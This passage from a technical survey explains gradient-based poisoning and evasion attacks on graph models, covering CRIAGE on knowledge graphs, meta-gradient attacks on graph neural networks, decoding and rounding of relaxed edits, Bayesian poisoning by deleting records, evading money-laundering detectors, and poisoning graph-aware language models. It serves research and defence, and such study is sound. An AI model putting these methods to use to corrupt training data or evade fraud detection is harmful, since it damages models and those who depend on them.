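4. Compute $p$, the estimate $g(z')$ and its gradient.
5. Move a small step against the gradient, $z'\leftarrow z'-\eta\nabla g(z')$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the search stops.
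7. Decode the final vector into a subject and a relation, for which Pezeshkpour and colleagues train a separate network, and add the resulting fact to the graph.

Writing $N$ and $D$ for the numerator and denominator of $g$, the gradient in step 4 is

$$\nabla g=\frac{\nabla N-g\,\nabla D}{D},\quad \nabla N=(1-p)\bigl[q-p\,(q^{\top}z')\,e_o\bigr],\quad \nabla D=p(1-p)\bigl[2H^{-1}z'+(1-2p)(z'^{\top}H^{-1}z')\,e_o\bigr]$$

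The only large product in it is $H^{-1}z'$, which the estimate needs anyway, so one step of the search takes about as long as scoring one candidate in full.

In the two-dimensional example, $H$ is the identity, $e_o=(1,0)$ and $z=(1,1)$. Suppose the search starts from $(-1,-1)$, the vector of the best valid edit $(b,r_2)$, where the estimated change is −1.05. The gradient there is (0.65, 0.23). A step with a learning rate of 1 leads to (−1.65, −1.23), where the estimate is −1.53. None of the six possible additions has that vector, but the search doesn't check this until the last step.

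### Why the search has no finite optimum

The next steps improve the estimate too, and so do all the steps after them. To see why, follow the line $z'=t(-1,-1)$ as $t$ grows. On this line $z'\cdot e_o=-t$, $q\cdot z'=-2t$ and $z'\cdot z'=2t^2$, so the estimate is

$$g=\frac{-2t\,\sigma(t)}{1+2t^2\,\sigma(t)\,\sigma(-t)}$$

The table compares it with the exact change, which again assumes that the old loss is quadratic around $e_o$. The numbers come from the published formula, not from an experiment on a trained model.

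| $t$ | CRIAGE estimate | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.05 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −1.91 | −1.34 |
| 5 | −7.5 | −1.37 |
| 10 | −19.8 | −1.27 |
| 100 | −200 | −1.05 |

As $t$ grows, $\sigma(t)$ approaches 1 and $\sigma(-t)$ shrinks exponentially, much faster than $t^2$ grows. The denominator therefore returns to 1 and the estimate approaches $-2t$, which has no lower bound. The exact change reaches a maximum of about 1.40 near $t=3.2$, then shrinks towards 1.

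The exact change has a limit because training stops changing the target's score once the model has fitted the false fact. On this line, the false fact's score is $z'=-tz$, where $z$ is the target's score. To fit the false fact, training only has to lower $z$ slightly below zero, and the larger $t$ is, the less far below zero it has to go. The target's score starts at 1 and, for very large $t$, ends just below 0.

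The estimate misses this because it approximates the gradient with a straight line at the object's old position. At $t=10$ the model assigns the false fact a probability near zero, so the pull is at full strength and its slope is nearly zero. The straight line therefore keeps the pull at full strength however far the object moves. The estimate sends $e_o$ from (1, 0) to about (−8.9, −9.9), where the false fact would have a score of 188. In the exact calculation, the object stops at about (0.37, −0.63), where the false fact has a score of 2.7 and a probability of 0.94.

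The toy example generalizes. Let $v$ be any direction for which both $q\cdot v$ and $e_o\cdot v$ are negative, and set $z'=tv$. As $t$ grows, $p$ vanishes exponentially and the estimate approaches $t\,(q\cdot v)$, which decreases without bound. Such a direction exists unless $q$ and $e_o$ point in exactly opposite directions. In that case $z=-cHe_o$ for some positive $c$, and the target's score $z\cdot e_o$ is negative. The unconstrained problem therefore has no finite optimum for any target that the model scores as more likely true than false, and those are the targets an attacker would want to suppress.

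The result therefore depends on when the search stops. Far out, where $p$ is close to zero, the gradient is $q$, so every step adds the same vector $-\eta q$. In the toy example, a hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.1 add about 10 to $t$. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tuned their gradient method's learning rate by grid search, but neither their paper nor its project page, *CRIAGE*, mentions a norm limit, a number of steps or a rule for stopping early.

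The direction of a runaway search is easier to predict than its length, because the search turns towards $-q=-H^{-1}z$. An attacker could compute that vector directly and skip the gradient steps. The Opposite Attack, one of Pezeshkpour and colleagues' baselines, does nearly this by decoding $-z$. The two directions coincide when $H$ is a multiple of the identity, as in the toy example, but real graphs constrain some directions much more than others.

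A norm limit, which caps the length of $z'$, would make the optimum finite. The longest vectors among the six valid additions have length $\sqrt5$, or 2.24. With the cap at that length, the best vector is about (−2.03, −0.95), with an estimated change of −1.73 and an exact change of −1.33. The best valid edit has an exact change of −1.00. The difference between the two exact changes, 0.33, is the relaxation gap, the damage that exists only in the continuous problem. A lower cap would keep the estimate more accurate, but a cap shorter than the vectors of real facts may rule out the best edit.

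Zhang and colleagues did publish a norm limit for their indirect attack in 2019. That attack works outwards from the target along a chain of neighbouring entities and chooses a desired shift for each one, with every shift having the same fixed length. For DistMult, the quantity they maximise is linear in the shift, so without the fixed length their problem would have no finite optimum either.

A cap on length still allows directions that no real fact can have. Bhardwaj and colleagues' formula for ConvE shows that the last operation producing $z'$ is an activation function that never returns a negative number. Every entry of a real $z'$ is therefore zero or positive, while $-z$ has no positive entries. An attacker on ConvE would do better to restrict the search to non-negative vectors, which only requires setting negative entries to zero after every step.

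### Giving every edit a weight

An attacker can avoid impossible vectors by keeping the list of real edits and relaxing only the decision whether to make each one. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to graph neural networks, which classify nodes by repeatedly combining each node's vector with those of its neighbours. For example, they can classify the papers in a citation network by topic. The model takes the graph as an adjacency matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 if not.

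A second matrix $S$ records the attack, with $S_{ij}=1$ if the attacker flips the pair, adding the edge if it is absent and deleting it if it is present. Apart from the diagonal, the edited graph is

$$A'=A+(1-2A)\circ S$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The relaxation lets each $S_{ij}$ be any number from 0 to 1. If $S_{ij}=0.3$ for an absent edge, the network receives an edge of weight 0.3, and the neighbour's vector counts for less than it would over a full edge. The loss now changes smoothly with $S$, and ordinary backpropagation gives its gradient.

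In an undirected graph of $N$ nodes, $S$ contains $n=N(N-1)/2$ separate numbers, which Xu and colleagues collect in a vector $s$. They replace the limit on the number of flips with the condition $\sum_i s_i\le B$. If the attacker later makes each flip with probability $s_i$, the sum is the expected number of flips, so the attack stays within the budget on average. A single draw may exceed the budget, so Xu and colleagues draw several graphs and keep the most damaging one within it.

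They optimise $s$ by projected gradient descent. Each iteration takes an ordinary gradient step, which may break the constraints, and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies them. Let $a$ be the vector after the gradient step, and let "clip" set negative entries to 0 and entries above 1 to 1. The projection is

$$\Pi(a)=\text{clip}(a-\mu)$$

where $\mu=0$ if the clipped entries already fit the budget. Otherwise $\mu$ is the positive number that brings their sum down to exactly $B$. The sum falls steadily as $\mu$ rises, so the attacker can find $\mu$ by bisection, halving an interval until it is narrow enough.

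The same method works on the toy knowledge graph, with one weight for each of the six additions and a budget of 1. All the weights start at zero, where the derivative of the target's score with respect to a fact's weight is the first-order change from the earlier table. Computing the gradient therefore amounts to enumerating the candidates and giving each a first-order score.

| Added pair | Gradient at zero weight | After a step of size 1 | After projection |
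|---|---|---|---|
| $(a,r_1)$ | +0.81 | −0.81 | 0 |
| $(a,r_2)$ | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| $(b,r_1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(b,r_2)$ | −1.46 | 1.46 | 1 |
| $(c,r_1)$ | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| $(c,r_2)$ | +0.57 | −0.57 | 0 |

Clipping alone would leave a total weight of 1.46. Subtracting $\mu=0.27$ before clipping brings the total to 1, all of it on $(b,r_2)$. The search finds the best valid edit in one step, and no vector can grow without limit because no weight can exceed 1. With a step half as large, the weights would be 0.73, 0.13 and 0.09 on the three harmful pairs, and the attacker would have to continue the search or draw a fact at random.

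Gradient search works only if the model accepts fractional edges, and some models do not. Graph transformers, which let every node attend to every other, often use whole-number properties of the graph, such as the number of neighbours or the length of the shortest path. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, rebuilt five of these models for test-time attacks. Each rebuilt model had to match the original on every ordinary graph, vary continuously between graphs, and need little extra time or memory. For example, if the original looks up one learned vector for nodes with two neighbours and another for nodes with three, the rebuilt model gives a node with 2.3 expected neighbours 70% of the first vector plus 30% of the second.

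Xu and colleagues' basic attack also keeps the model's parameters fixed, so it is an evasion attack. For a model that will be retrained, they alternate between a gradient step that improves the model on the altered graph and a projected step that worsens the graph for the current model. The second step treats the parameters as constants and ignores how retraining on the edited graph would change them. This does no harm if the model has converged and its training loss is exactly the negative of the attacker's loss, because small changes in the parameters then have no first-order effect on either loss. But a poisoner usually wants mistakes on the unlabelled nodes, while the victim trains on the labelled ones, so the change in the parameters matters.

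### Differentiating through training

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, included that response by differentiating through the whole training run. If training takes steps $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_k,A)$, every $\theta_k$ after the first depends on the graph. After $T$ steps, the gradient of the loss $\ell$ that the attacker wants to raise is

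$$\frac{d\ell}{dA}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta_T}\frac{d\theta_T}{dA},\qquad \frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{dA}=\frac{d\theta_k}{dA}-\alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_k,A)$$

This derivative is a meta-gradient, a term from meta-learning, where researchers use such derivatives to tune the settings of a training procedure. Here the graph takes the place of those settings.

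A model with one parameter illustrates the recursion. Suppose that training pulls $\theta$ towards $1+x$, where $x$ is 1 if the attacker makes a certain edit and 0 otherwise, and that each step covers half the remaining distance. Starting from zero, the derivative of $\theta$ with respect to $x$ is 0.5 after one step, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and it approaches 1. An attacker who differentiates through only two steps therefore measures three quarters of the edit's final effect. In a real network this fraction can differ between edits, so a short run may rank them wrongly.

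Zügner and Günnemann use the meta-gradient to choose edits but never move along it. Subtracting a multiple of it from the adjacency matrix would produce a dense table of fractions. They stay at an ordinary graph and score every possible flip by

$$\text{score}(i,j)=\frac{d\ell}{dA_{ij}}\,(1-2A_{ij})$$

The factor in brackets is 1 for an absent edge and −1 for a present one, because deleting an edge lowers its entry. The attacker makes the flip with the highest score, retrains the model from scratch on the altered graph, recomputes the scores and repeats until the budget runs out. Because each edge is always either present or absent, the attacker can check exactly whether a flip meets given conditions before making it. Zügner and Günnemann skip any flip that would isolate a node or noticeably change the distribution of the number of neighbours per node.

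Their attacker knows the graph and the training labels but not the victim's model, and computes the meta-gradients on a simplified two-layer network. The attacker estimates the loss on unlabelled nodes by predicting their labels and treating the predictions as true. The table gives the share of unlabelled nodes that a standard graph convolutional network misclassified after training on each graph, with 5% of the edges changed. Cora-ML and Citeseer are citation networks, and PolBlogs is a network of political blogs.

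| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| Random flips guided by the true classes | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Gradient that ignores training | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Full meta-gradient | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

The gradient that ignores training did worse on all three graphs than random flips that deleted edges within a class and added them between classes. Nearly all the damage depended on the second term of the meta-gradient. Another test supports this by showing that the false edges harm training far more than they confuse a model that has already been trained. Zügner and Günnemann poisoned Cora-ML with a much larger budget, a quarter of the edges, then trained models on the clean and poisoned graphs and tested each on both. Models trained on the clean graph had an accuracy of 0.85 on that graph and 0.83 on the poisoned one, while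 models trained on the poisoned graph reached only about 0.5 on either.

The evidence on shorter runs is mixed. Zügner and Günnemann differentiated through 100 training steps in the main experiment and warn that using 10 can weaken the attack considerably. With 10 steps, the misclassification rate fell from 34.6% to 29.9% on Citeseer and from 22.5% to 17.4% on PolBlogs, but rose to 29.7% on Cora-ML.

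More recent attacks use the same kind of gradient with fewer training runs. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* targets variational graph auto-encoders, which represent each node by a probability distribution over vectors and predict edges from those vectors. The attacker trains one substitute model, adds up the attack loss over all its training epochs, computes a single meta-gradient from the total and uses it to select all the edits. This avoids retraining after each edit, but the scores of candidate edits no longer reflect the edits already made.

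*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) uses graphs poisoned by Zügner and Günnemann's method to attack language models that accept a graph as input. In these systems, a small network called the projector turns information about nodes into token embeddings for the language model. The experimenters retrain the projector on the poisoned graph, which is how the attack's edits reach the language model.

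In *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined meta-gradients with a full relaxation. They treat every entry of the adjacency matrix as an adjustable edge probability, and replace complete retraining with a single training step from an already trained model. They apply the budget only at the end, when they draw the required number of flips from the entries that have changed most. On their benchmarks, the attack did nearly as much damage as the best one-flip-at-a-time methods, using about a sixth of the time and an eleventh of the GPU memory. Its running time doesn't increase with the budget, because one optimisation serves every budget.

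### Time and memory

A search with one weight per edit still takes longer when there are more candidates, unlike the free-vector search. In the table, $N$ is the number of nodes and $T$ is the number of training steps. The rows for meta-gradients show the result of Zügner and Günnemann's own analysis multiplied by the number of flips.

| Search | Time grows with | Memory grows with |
|---|---|---|
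| Enumeration with the CRIAGE estimate | candidates × $d^2$ | $d^2$ |
| Free vector with the CRIAGE estimate | steps × $d^2$ | $d^2$ |
| Exact meta-gradient, one flip at a time | flips × $T$ × $N^2$ | $N^2$ + $T$ × parameters |
| Approximate meta-gradient, one flip at a time | flips × $T$ × $N^2$ | $N^2$ |

Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't report how many steps a free-vector search takes. If it takes 1,000, it would finish in less than a thousandth of a second at the previous section's rate of $10^{11}$ operations a second, compared with four seconds for enumerating YAGO3-10. Both searches also need $H$, which takes up to a second to build, so the attacker saves only a few seconds on one target. For all 5,000 test facts, the search time falls from five hours to about four seconds, which is less than the time needed to build the Hessians.

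The continuous search has a larger advantage when the attacker makes several edits jointly. There are too many combinations of three added facts to enumerate, but the continuous search optimizes only 600 numbers when $d=200$. The attacker would need an estimate for the whole group and would have to limit the norm of each vector.

Meta-gradients save time differently, by scoring every possible edge flip in one backward pass. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes, which gives about 3.9 million possible flips, nearly as many as the possible additions for one YAGO3-10 target. Choosing the first flip by retraining once per candidate would take about 3.9 million training runs, while the meta-gradient takes one. Changing 5% of the edges then takes about 400 runs, one per flip.

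Memory limits how large a graph these methods can handle. The exact method must store all the parameters from every training step and a score for every pair of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann's approximation adds up ordinary gradients during training without storing each step's parameters, but it still needs the $N^2$ scores. They put the practical limit at roughly 20,000 nodes on a commodity GPU and suggest filtering out unpromising pairs before computing gradients for the rest.

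*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) replaces the filter with random blocks, so the attacker optimises only a random selection of the entries at a time. According to *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), the attacker keeps the promising entries in each round and replaces the others with new random ones. On small graphs, the block method did about as well as optimising the full matrix, and sometimes better. Block size mattered more on larger graphs. *Poisoning × Evasion* applies the method to poisoning as well as evasion.

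*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) attacked a defended network at test time on a citation graph of 169,000 nodes, using blocks of a million edges and 200 rounds of resampling. The graph has about 14 billion possible edges, so the search examined at most 1.4% of them. Even so, the defended network did slightly worse than an undefended one. At this size, a continuous search depends on sampling, like Zhang and colleagues' enumeration of false facts, but the continuous search can improve its sample from round to round.

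A knowledge graph makes the memory problem worse, because it needs a separate adjacency matrix for every relation. Bhardwaj and colleagues say this is why attacks designed for ordinary graphs don't scale to knowledge graphs. In YAGO3-10, one matrix over 123,170 entities has 15 billion entries and takes 61 gigabytes at four bytes each. The matrices for all 37 relations take 2.2 terabytes.

Those figures apply to an attacker who may add any fact. If every false fact must share the target's object, only 4.56 million weights remain, and they fit in 18 megabytes. Projected gradient descent is therefore practical for a single target, even on a graph of this size. Indirect edits, which may involve any pair of entities, and attacks on the accuracy of the whole model still require the full 2.2 terabytes.

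## How is an optimised vector turned back into a valid record?

The gradient search for a false fact ends with a vector $z'$, but the attacker can only add to the graph a fact made up of a subject, a relation and an object, so a decoder must convert the vector into one. Even a perfect decoder reduces the damage by the relaxation gap, which is the difference between the damage from $z'$ and the damage from the best valid edit. A poor decoder reduces it further by returning some other edit.

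In the two-dimensional example with the norm limit, the valid vector nearest to the continuous optimum belongs to $(b,r_2)$, the best valid edit. A good decoder would therefore return that edit and lose only the gap of 0.33. A decoder that recovered the correct subject but the wrong relation would return $(b,r_1)$, which leaves the target's score unchanged.

### Why most vectors match no fact

Each of the 4.56 million possible additions for one YAGO3-10 target corresponds to a point in the 200-dimensional space. These points are sparse, since the entries of a vector can have $2^{200}$, or about $1.6\times10^{60}$, sign patterns, and the valid pairs occupy at most 4.56 million of them. The gradient search is not constrained to stop at one of these points.

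Different facts can also map to the same point, because DistMult multiplies the subject's vector by the relation's and different pairs can have the same product. If the example had a third relation with the vector (2, 2), the pair $(c,r_3)$ would have the vector (1, −2), the same as $(a,r_2)$, and no decoder could distinguish the two. Nearly identical vectors are probably common in real graphs, because training gives similar embeddings to entities that appear in similar facts.

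Such collisions are a limited problem for the attacker because two pairs with the same vector have the same CRIAGE estimate. Their true effects differ only because training also changes the embeddings of the subject and relation.

### A network that names the subject and relation

Pezeshkpour and colleagues decode the vector with an inverter network, which they train as the second half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first encodes an input and the second reconstructs the input from the code. The encoder is the link-prediction model itself, which looks up the embeddings of a subject and a relation and computes $z'$. They keep the encoder fixed and train the decoder to recover the subject and relation from $z'$.

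For DistMult, the decoder passes the vector through one linear layer and then through two separate linear layers, one with an output for every entity and the other with an output for every relation. It picks the entity and the relation with the highest outputs. For ConvE, the decoder first applies a deconvolutional layer, which roughly reverses a convolution. Each combination of model and graph needs its own inverter.

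Picking the subject and relation separately makes decoding fast. On YAGO3-10, the network computes 123,207 outputs without checking the 4.56 million subject-relation pairs. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the inverters recovered the right answer.

| Recovered | WN18, DistMult | WN18, ConvE | YAGO3-10, DistMult | YAGO3-10, ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 93.4 | 96.1 | 97.2 | 98.1 |
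| Relation | 91.3 | 95.3 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| Both | 89.5 | 94.2 | 96.4 | 98.0 |

Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured this accuracy on the vectors of real subject-relation pairs from the test sets, so every input had an exact answer, which an optimised vector almost never has. The pairs also came from true facts, while a damaging false fact may combine a subject with a relation it never has, such as Al Jazira Club with playsFor. So the 96.4% for DistMult on YAGO3-10 doesn't show how much of the damage survives decoding. Some does, because the complete attack lowers Hits@1 on both large graphs, but this doesn't separate the loss in decoding from the weaknesses of the search.

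Recovery accuracy can also make a decoder look worse than it is. The inverter for DistMult confuses relations more often on WN18, which has only 18 of them, than on YAGO3-10. One likely reason is that WN18 contains pairs of inverse relations, such as "is a kind of" and "has as a kind". DistMult gives a triple the same score when its subject and object are swapped, so training probably gives two inverse relations similar vectors. Confusing them would then hardly change $z'$ or the estimated damage.

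To avoid depending on a single answer from the inverter, an attacker can combine its 100 highest-ranked subjects with all 37 relations, compute the full CRIAGE estimate for each of the 3,700 candidates, and add the best one. Computing the estimates takes about three milliseconds at the rate assumed earlier. This method combines the two kinds of search, using the gradient to produce a shortlist and enumeration to choose from it.

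### Comparing the vector with every pair

For DistMult, Pezeshkpour and colleagues mention maximum inner-product search as an alternative to the inverter. It returns the pair whose vector has the largest inner product with the optimised one. They chose the inverter because they wanted one approach for several models. To run the search, the attacker takes each relation, multiplies the optimised vector by the relation's embedding, position by position, and finds the entity whose embedding has the largest inner product with the result.

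A full scan of YAGO3-10, which compares the optimised vector with every pair, takes about $1.8\times10^9$ operations, or 0.02 seconds. Computing the numerator of the CRIAGE estimate for every candidate takes about 0.05 seconds. An attacker with enough compute for the scan can therefore estimate the damage of every pair directly, and has little reason to run the gradient search for a single edit. An approximate index could avoid the full scan but might miss the best match. The same comparison would work for ConvE if the attacker stored the vectors of all the pairs in advance.

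Maximum inner-product search is biased towards long vectors. In the example, the vector of $(c,r_2)$ is (0.5, 1). Its inner product with itself is 1.25, but its inner product with (1, 2), the vector of $(a,r_1)$, is 2.5. The search therefore returns $(a,r_1)$ even when the input is exactly the vector of $(c,r_2)$. It also returns the wrong pair for $(c,r_1)$, so it recovers only four of the six pairs. These mistakes matter little because each wrong pair's vector points in the same direction as the right one's, and the pairs' exact effects on the target differ by about 0.01 or less.

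A decoder with only linear layers can recover at most five of the six pairs, because the vector of $(c,r_2)$ lies inside the triangle formed by the three vectors that use $r_1$. If it decodes that vector as $(c,r_1)$, a fact that would raise the target's score by 0.44 becomes one that lowers it by 0.15, so the more accurate decoder makes the more harmful mistake. The vectors are far easier to separate in 200 dimensions, which fits the high accuracies in the table, but accuracy is still a poor measure of how much of the intended damage survives decoding.

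Inner-product search has one advantage when the gradient search keeps making the vector longer. Lengthening the vector scales every inner product by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, so once the direction has settled, the result doesn't depend on when the search stops. If that direction is $-H^{-1}z$, inner-product search returns the pair with the lowest $z^{\top}H^{-1}z'$, which is the numerator of the CRIAGE estimate without the factor $1-p$. The gradient search and decoder together then give the same result as enumerating the pairs and ranking them by this cruder score.

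### Finding facts that would produce the desired embeddings

*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) optimises entity embeddings instead of the vector of a fact. Its attack, ROAR, targets systems that answer questions with several conditions, such as "Which measure counters malware that targets this program and launches this kind of attack?" These systems compute an embedding for the question and return the entities with the closest embeddings. Some variants of ROAR also manipulate the question, but only the one that adds false facts is data poisoning.

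The attacker in this variant knows only part of the graph, 50% or 70% by default, and trains a substitute model on that part. In the first of two search steps, the attacker optimises the embeddings of a few entities (those mentioned in the targeted questions and their neighbours) and keeps all other embeddings fixed. The loss is lower when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer to targeted questions and the correct answer to all others.

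In the second step, the attacker looks for facts that would pull the embeddings to these positions during training. Let $\phi_v$ be the optimised embedding of entity $v$, and let $\psi_r$ here be the network that predicts where entities with relation $r$ to $v$ should lie. For every relation and every entity $v'$ outside the optimised group, the attacker computes

$$\text{fit}(v,r,v')=-\,\text{distance}\bigl(\psi_r(\phi_v),\ \phi_{v'}\bigr)$$

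and adds the facts with the highest fit, 100 of them by default. If the facts reproduce the desired embeddings poorly, the attacker can repeat both steps.

ROAR decodes by enumeration. Its graph of cyber threats has 178,000 entities and 23 relations, which gives about 4.1 million possible facts for each optimised entity before any filtering. Pezeshkpour and colleagues avoided enumeration because they faced a similar number.

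Like the score in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 attack, ROAR's fit score measures how plausible a fact would be after a desired shift. Unlike that score, it doesn't subtract the fact's plausibility before the shift. A fact that is already plausible under the model can therefore have a high fit, even though adding it would move the embeddings very little.

The table gives the share of targeted questions for which the attacker's chosen answer ranked in the top five. Xi and colleagues adapted two earlier link-prediction attacks for comparison, and the third column shows the better of the two for each type of question.

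| Question about | No attack | Better earlier attack | ROAR, false facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Mitigation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Treatment | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Freebase facts | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| WordNet facts | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The false facts had little effect on other questions, where both MRR and the share of correct answers in the top five fell by 0.05 or less. In a second set of tests, the attacker would accept any wrong answer, and ROAR again did more damage than the earlier attacks. On Freebase, for example, the share of questions with the correct answer in the top five fell from 0.67 to 0.33.

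These results don't show how well the second step works, because Xi and colleagues have no ablation that replaces only the matching rule or only the optimised embeddings. They attribute ROAR's lead to its loss, which takes account of sampled questions, while the earlier attacks only bring the embeddings of the mentioned entities closer to the desired answer.

In their tests of different budgets, attacks that promoted a chosen answer became weaker when the number of false facts rose to 200. A larger budget can't hurt an attacker who picks the best set of edits, because the attacker can leave part of it unused. So some facts with a fairly high fit must weaken the attack. Xi and colleagues suggest that the matching step adds noise, and that picking facts one by one ignores how they interfere with each other.

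### Rounding to whole numbers

When an attacker can delete or copy records, each record $i$ has a weight $w_i$ equal to the number of times it appears in the edited data, so 0 means the record is deleted and 1 means it is unchanged. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, used such weights to attack Bayesian analysis, which expresses its conclusions as a probability distribution called the posterior. A weight of 0.4 multiplies a record's contribution to the log-likelihood by 0.4, but no dataset can contain 0.4 of a record. Carreau and colleagues therefore optimised real-valued weights and rounded them at the end.

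Their rounding rule returns a closest valid solution. It first rounds each weight's distance from 1 down to a whole number. It then rounds back up the distances whose fractional part is above one half, largest fractions first, as far as the budget allows. With a budget of two edits, for example, the weights 0.2, 0.4, 1.3 and 1 become 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the attacker deletes the first two records.

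Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, use the same rule and bound the loss it causes. Let $F(w)$ be the quantity that the attacker minimises, such as the squared distance between the posterior mean of one parameter and the value the attacker wants. If $w$ is the relaxed solution and $\hat w$ the rounded one, then

$$F(\hat w)-F(w)\ \le\ \nabla F(w)^{\top}(\hat w-w)+\frac{\xi}{2}\,\lVert\hat w-w\rVert^2$$

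The left side is the loss from rounding. The first term on the right is the slope of $F$ at the relaxed solution multiplied by the rounding move, which would be the change in $F$ if $F$ were linear. The second term allows for curvature. The constant $\xi$ is the largest absolute curvature of $F$ in the allowed region, and the squared length is small only if the weights are already close to whole numbers.

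If $F$ is convex and $w$ is its exact minimum over the relaxed weights, the right side also limits how much worse the rounded attack is than the best whole-number attack, because no whole-number attack can have a lower $F$ than the relaxed minimum. Naveiro and colleagues' objective is generally not convex, and they don't know $\xi$ in practice, so the bound shows when rounding is safe but doesn't give the attacker a usable number.

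Rounding can undo the progress made by optimisation. Suppose the data are 1, 1, 1 and 5, the posterior mean is their weighted average, and an attacker with one edit wants to move this average from 2 to 1.5. Gradient descent with small steps, starting from weights of 1, ends with a weight of 1.12 on each of the three ones and 0.48 on the five, which gives a weighted average of 1.5. Rounding these weights deletes the five and lowers the average to 1, which is as far from the target as the original average was.

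In this example $F$ reaches its minimum at the relaxed solution, so the slope there is zero and the whole loss comes from the curvature term. A greedy attacker who always makes the single change with the steepest gradient would also delete the five. An attacker who enumerated the eight possible edits would find that adding another 1 is better, because it moves the average to 1.8.

Naveiro and colleagues compared two rounding attacks, which differ only in their gradient method, with two attacks that use whole numbers throughout. One of the whole-number attacks, the greedy attack, changes one weight by one unit, re-estimates the gradient and repeats. The other, the one-shot attack, estimates the gradient once, on the clean data, and uses the resulting ranking to choose all its edits.

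In a simulated regression with 200 records, the attacker tried to move the posterior mean of one coefficient from about 2 to 0. The two rounding attacks and the greedy attack performed about equally well, and all three brought the mean very close to 0 with a budget of 100 edits. The greedy attack's results varied more between runs at large budgets. The one-shot attack did much worse because its ranking became outdated as the edits moved the posterior.

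The rounding attacks clearly did better on real data. Naveiro and colleagues used 152 soil samples from the banks of the Meuse and a model in which frequent flooding goes with higher zinc levels. The attacker tried to move the posterior mean of the flooding coefficient from 0.42 towards 0, and could only delete samples. With 20 deletions the rounding attacks were close to 0, and one of the best runs reached 0.05. The greedy attack needed 30 deletions to get there, and the one-shot attack didn't reach 0 with any budget up to 40.

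Noise may explain part of the difference. In the soil model, the attacker estimates every gradient from posterior samples that are correlated and only approximate. The greedy attack makes a whole deletion based on each noisy estimate, and in this experiment it couldn't undo earlier deletions. The relaxed search takes many small steps, so errors in the estimates can partly cancel. It also takes more computation, because it needs new posterior samples at every step, while the greedy attack needs them about once per edit.

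Rounding caused visible errors in both experiments. At larger budgets, the rounding attacks on the soil data could push the coefficient past 0. The same happened in the simulation when the two input variables were very strongly correlated, although the relaxed solution was exactly on target. Overshooting matters less if the attacker only needs to cross a threshold. In another test, deleting seven of 919 homes from a radon survey reversed a decision to treat a house for radon. The attacker aimed 50 units beyond the point where the decision changes and ended up 24 units beyond it.

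### Sampling several solutions

If the relaxed weights are probabilities, the attacker can draw complete edits from them. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi et al., 2026) describes an attack of this kind on models that detect money laundering. The attack leaves the trained model unchanged, so it is evasion, but a poisoner could decode in the same way. For every transaction, the attacker optimises the probability of redirecting it and a probability distribution over its new recipients. The attacker then repeatedly draws a set of transactions to redirect and a recipient for each, measures how well the model detects laundering on each resulting graph, and keeps the draw with the worst detection.

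In the tests on realistic transaction data, Heijmans and colleagues made 50 draws, which have a 92% chance of including at least one from the most damaging 5% of all possible draws. Picking the best of 50 also helps an attacker who redirects transactions at random, so they gave the random baseline 50 draws too. Otherwise, readers could mistake the benefit of this selection for an effect of the gradient. The optimised attack still did more damage than the baseline whenever the attacker could redirect at least 2% of the illicit transactions. It reduced the area under the precision–recall curve, a standard measure of detection, by up to a fifth.

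Selection takes much more work for a poisoner than it did for Heijmans and colleagues. They only had to run a trained model on each draw, but a poisoner has to train a model on each draw or rely on an estimate of its effect.

Sampling and rounding can give very different results from the same relaxed solution. Suppose the budget is two edits and ten possible edits each have a weight of 0.2. Rounding each weight to the nearest whole number gives no edits. Sampling each edit independently, with its weight as the probability, gives two edits on average, but 11% of samples contain none and 32% exceed the budget. Keeping the two edits with the largest weights always uses the full budget, but when weights are nearly equal, the choice of edits depends on small differences between them.

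In *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026), an attacker adds nodes to a training graph and later requests their deletion, aiming to make the approximate removal procedure damage the model. The attacker gives each possible edge of an added node an unrestricted variable, which a sigmoid function maps to a weight between 0 and 1. After the last gradient step, the attacker keeps the $B$ edges with the largest weights for each added node.

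They prove that this gives the nearest valid solution, assuming every node uses its whole budget. If the budget is only an upper limit, dropping all edges with weights below one half, as in Carreau and colleagues' rule, would give a nearer solution. The attacker may still do more damage by using the whole budget, since distance from the relaxed solution is only a rough guide to damage.

Zhang, Wang and Wang also explain why they round only once. Suppose that an edge's weight starts at 0 and each gradient step would add 0.2. If the attacker rounds after every step, the weight returns to 0 each time and the edge is never added. If the attacker waits, the weight reaches 0.6 after three steps and rounds to 1.

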